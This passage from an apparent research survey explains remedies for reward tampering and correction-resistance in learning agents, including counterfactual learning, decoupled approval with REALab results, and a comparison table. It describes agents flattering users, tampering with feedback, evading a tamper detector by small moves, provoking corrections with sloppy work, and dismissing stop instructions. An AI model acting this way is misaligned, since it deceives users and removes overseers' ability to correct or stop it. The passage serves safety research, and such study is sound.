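*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the rule so that the agent prefers to accept updates. Each action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. The agent values both versions as if it were going to reject updates, then adds a small bonus, δ, to the version that accepts. In the cake example, rejecting the programmer's answer would be worth 1.5 and accepting it 1.5 + δ. However, most of the value still comes from a future in which the goal never changes, so the agent has little reason to prepare for its next goal.

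### Learning what people would have said

Counterfactual learning defines the agent's goal by what people would have told it in other circumstances. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the agent could choose its own goal by writing the contents of an envelope. The designers can instead tell it to maximise the reward function they would have put in the envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still forge a message, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the designers would have written.

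To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a default policy π₀. For each environment μ that the agent might be in, they work out the histories that π₀ would produce and the goals that the original process would learn from them:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent can follow any policy, but π₀ alone determines which goal counts as correct in each environment, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable.

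If the default policy in the cake example is to ask the programmer, the agent has no reason to avoid the question when it foresees the answer, as under conservation of expected ethics. Unlike the indifferent agent, it still gains from asking when it can't foresee the answer.

The method also works in the case of the 101 informants. If the default is to ask one of them at random, the cake goal has a probability of 100/101 no matter whom the agent actually asks. One cake is then worth about 0.99 and three deaths about 0.03. Raising 1,000 new people who favour death wouldn't change this, because those people don't exist under the default policy.

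*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a more practical example. A robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. Half the customers are underage, and the robot misjudges a customer's age by looks a third of the time. It can check a customer's identity card, but it loses a point for doing so. A human checks 1% of the remaining customers, corrects any mistake and deducts a point for it.

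The robot gives everybody a wristband, because it can then sell everybody a drink. This scores 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. The designers can fix this with the default policy "always check the card". A drink then counts as correct if the customer would have had a wristband under that policy, that is, if the customer is an adult. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It never has to follow the default policy itself, which would score −1 per customer.

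### The cost of relying on a counterfactual

The choice of default policy can determine the goal. In the grid with two parents, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. A default that seems neutral, such as never turning the agent on, may also be hard to interpret, because the designers might then not have written a goal for it at all.

The agent then has to estimate what would have happened under the default. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can learn to do this if people respond to events the same way in the real world and the imagined one. This is an advantage over direct learning, in which the designers must specify how people's words relate to their wishes. But the estimate is likely to get worse over time. After a year with an assistant, a user may have a different job and different colleagues, and nobody can observe what they would have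 wanted without the assistant. Everitt and colleagues add that the calculations can require a lot of computing power.

The agent may also ignore a real correction. Suppose an assistant's default policy is to ask the user on Monday what to write and then do nothing. On Wednesday the user sees one of the assistant's notes, realises that the instructions were wrong, and changes them. Under the default policy, the assistant would have written no note, so the user would not have made the correction. An assistant that follows the formula strictly therefore carries on with Monday's instructions.

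Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the method is not useful when people want actual control over an agent in the real world. They propose instead using real events that the agent can't influence. At the concert, the robot would earn or lose reward for drinks only when a human had checked the customer's card. It usually can't tell which customers have been checked, so it has to treat every customer as if they might have been. Its behaviour then depends on real checks, but the method requires a source of checks that the robot can't affect, and in this example only about one customer in a hundred counts towards the reward for drinks.

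### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Decoupled approval changes how an agent trains and doesn't require it to estimate what people would have said. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. Such an assistant may change its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for example by making the user more inclined to give high ratings. The companion paper, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), adds the example of a system that gets its user addicted to games because the user's wishes then become easier to predict.

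In this method, a supervisor scores how good an action is overall, including its long-term effects, so at each step the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval, without planning for later reward. Each time, it picks two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

Suppose an assistant can write a summary, which the user would normally score at 1, or flatter the user, which the user would normally score at 0. Flattery puts the user in a good mood and adds 10 to whatever score comes next. If the assistant asks about the action it has just taken, the summary gets 1 and the flattery gets 10, so it learns to flatter. If it chooses the two actions separately, and flatters half the time, the average scores are

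asking about the summary = 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

asking about flattery = 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Flattery has raised both scores equally, so the summary still leads by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that when tampering adds the same amount to every score, the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering.

### Tampering in a simulated world

The method was tested in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which agents collect apples. The agent receives feedback through pairs of blocks, and the distance between the blocks represents the score. It can change the score it sees by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to leave it until last.

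| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, using Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, using Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, using policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, using policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

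Even the agent with secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, which is probably about the rate of accidents. Much of the improvement came from having agents learn from approval without planning ahead, because those agents didn't seek out chances to tamper. They still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, and decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering.

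The penalty for tampering failed, although the detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. An agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These experiments used a lot of feedback. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, although many stopped improving much sooner. A person giving one judgement a second would need more than three years without a break to judge that many steps. Uesato and colleagues note that other approval-based methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the amount needed may fall. But decoupling also makes each judgement harder, because the supervisor must assess an action without seeing its results. In the experiments, the scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were far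 more reliable than a person's would be.

The method also does not correct for tampering that raises the score of only one action. Suppose flattery convinces the user that flattery is useful, adding 10 to scores for flattery and nothing to scores for summaries. If the assistant flatters half the time, flattery averages 5 and the summary gets 1. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and consider their own assumption too strong for many real settings. They suggest the method might still work if the agent rarely chooses these actions. In this example, flattery's average score is ten times the probability of flattering, so the summary scores higher as long as the assistant flatters less than 10% of the time.

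### Correcting an agent in use

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory conflicts with ordinary practice. They write that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is because people decide whether to step in partly by looking at what the agent does.

Suppose the office assistant has the report goal, but its user can replace it with the note goal at any time. The user will do this with probability 20% if the reports are good and 80% if they are sloppy. Good reports are worth 5, sloppy ones 3 and notes 9. If the designers score the assistant by the goal it ends up with,

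writing good reports = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8

writing sloppy reports = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8

So the assistant works badly to provoke the correction. Soares and colleagues similarly point out that if shutting down earns too much reward, an agent may do harm to make someone press its off button.

The designers could avoid this by settling the whole learning process in advance and never changing it. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that this demands a lot. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" requires exact definitions of "asking" and "parent", and the designers could not later correct a mistake in either.

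Some people hope that uncertainty about its goals will make an agent accept correction, since it needs people to tell it what they want. Soares and colleagues argue that this works only for questions the designers left open. In their example, an agent tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and its designers expect to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The agent tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but resists attempts to stop it from drugging them.

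An agent can also become too certain of its goal to defer. Suppose a plan is worth 10 under goal A and −100 under goal B, and stopping is worth 0. A person tells the agent to stop, which is nine times as likely if B is correct as if A is. If the agent began with even odds, its probability for A falls to 10% and it stops. If it was already 99.9% sure of A, the probability falls only to about 99.1%. Continuing is worth about 0.991 × 10 − 0.009 × 100 = 9.0, so the agent carries on.

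Dismissing the correction is the right decision if the agent has reasoned correctly from good assumptions, because the person is then probably mistaken. But the designers want to be able to stop the agent in case its assumptions are bad. An agent that misreads what people say, or whose list of candidate goals omits the correct one, can become just as certain and dismiss the correction for the same reason. The objection is therefore strongest where designers have the least confidence in their model of people.

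### Combining learning with correction

Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns its goal through an uninfluenceable process that the user may replace. When the agent plans, it assumes that its present process will stay in place, even if it can predict that the user will change it. In the example above, the assistant would use the report goal to score the two kinds of report, at 5 and 3, and so would write good ones. If the learning process caused trouble, the user could replace it with one that always gave the same reward function.

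The learning process as a whole is still riggable by the formal definition, because sloppy work would still make the user more likely to change the goal. The agent just ignores what it could gain from this. The conflict that Armstrong and colleagues describe is therefore serious for an agent that scores itself by whichever goal it ends up with, but designers can reduce it by changing how the agent plans.

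The compromise shares some of the drawbacks of indifference. An agent that disregards future changes to its goal has no reason to protect the means of making them. It may also undo its own work, for example by collecting rocks until the user corrects it and then clearing them away to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it is more important to protect the agent's goal from accidents or to let the user change it.

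A reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that an agent which doesn't resist changes won't resist a saboteur either. Armstrong answered that the agent would be indifferent only to changes made in an approved way, such as through certain conversations with certain people, and would resist all others. The designers must then define the approved way in advance, precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy the definition by other means. That is still much less to get right than a complete account of how to learn what people want. Another commenter thought this was the point of the method, because with an early system it is far easier to define an input that programmers control than to define people's true values.

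Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for learning processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify during use than fully unriggable ones. With such a process, an assistant might be able to raise the chance of a correction from 20% to only 21%, so it would have much less to gain than if it could raise the chance to 80%. A designer would still have to measure the assistant's influence, which could grow as it learned more about its user.

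### The remedies compared

The table also includes the remedies from earlier sections. They address different causes of the bias, so designers can combine many of them.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it assumes | What it costs | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring outcomes by the values the agent will then hold | Refusing to learn in order to keep present values | The agent can predict its later values | Leaves a reason to steer those values | Worked examples |
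| Conservation of expected ethics, in its stronger form | Steering towards an easy goal, on average or in particular circumstances | Designers know in advance how each relevant fact bears on the goal | May be too strict for any practical agent | Worked examples |
| Consistency-preserving actions | Faking a reward signal to change beliefs about the goal | The agent's two sets of beliefs agree when its sensor works | A mismatch can rule out honest actions | Proof for a single action; simulation with 20 states |
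| Majority vote among reports from different states | False readings that come from a few states | Few states distort reports | Needs many reports; fails if the same error appears everywhere | Proof |
| Direct learning | Forging evidence about a fixed goal | A correct model of how people's words relate to their wishes | May dismiss real corrections or press people for answers | Proofs and small examples |
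| Counterfactual learning | Steering the learning process | A suitable default policy, and good estimates of its results | May ignore corrections; heavy computation | Proof; simulation in a grid of 12 squares |
| Value-change indifference | Causing or preventing an approved change of goal | A clear definition of an approved change | No reason to ask questions, protect the means of correction or prepare for the next goal | Proofs and worked examples |
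| Planning as if the learning process will never change | Resisting or provoking a correction | Changes to the process don't affect the world directly | Inconsistent plans; no reason to protect the means of correction | Causal analysis and a small example |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering that raises all scores equally | Accurate approval from a supervisor | Much feedback, and harder judgements; misses self-aggrandizing actions | Proofs; simulated three-dimensional world |
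| Detecting bad behaviour, then penalising it or removing it from the training data | Behaviour that the detector recognises | The detector has no gaps | The agent may learn subtler behaviour | Failed in a simulated world and with a chatbot's simulated users |
| Allowing only plans that do at least as well as inaction under every later preference | Harmful influence on people's preferences | The system knows all those preferences | May rule out everything except inaction | Small hypothetical examples |
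| Normalisation | An advantage that comes only from a function's scale | A meaningful set of options to compare | Can remove a good reason to favour the easier goal | Proofs and worked examples |
| Planning several questions ahead | Leaving a hard goal unexamined | The agent can predict how answers will affect later questions | Heavy computation | Worked example |
| Observing people in new circumstances | Mistaking a lack of opportunity for contentment | Preferences stay the same in both settings | Needs a second setting or an intervention | Proof for a standard model of choice |
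| Pessimism about uncertain rewards | Choosing answers that the reward model overrates | The method can tell which scores are unreliable | Misses good but unusual answers | Language models on mathematics, reasoning and science questions |
| Collecting fresh human judgements | Repeated use of the same overrated answers | People can recognise a bad answer | Continuing labour, with smaller gains each time | Experiments with retrained reward models |
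| Fixing the labels before training | A model changing its own standard of correctness | The first labels are good enough | Mistakes in the labels remain | Language model on mathematics problems |
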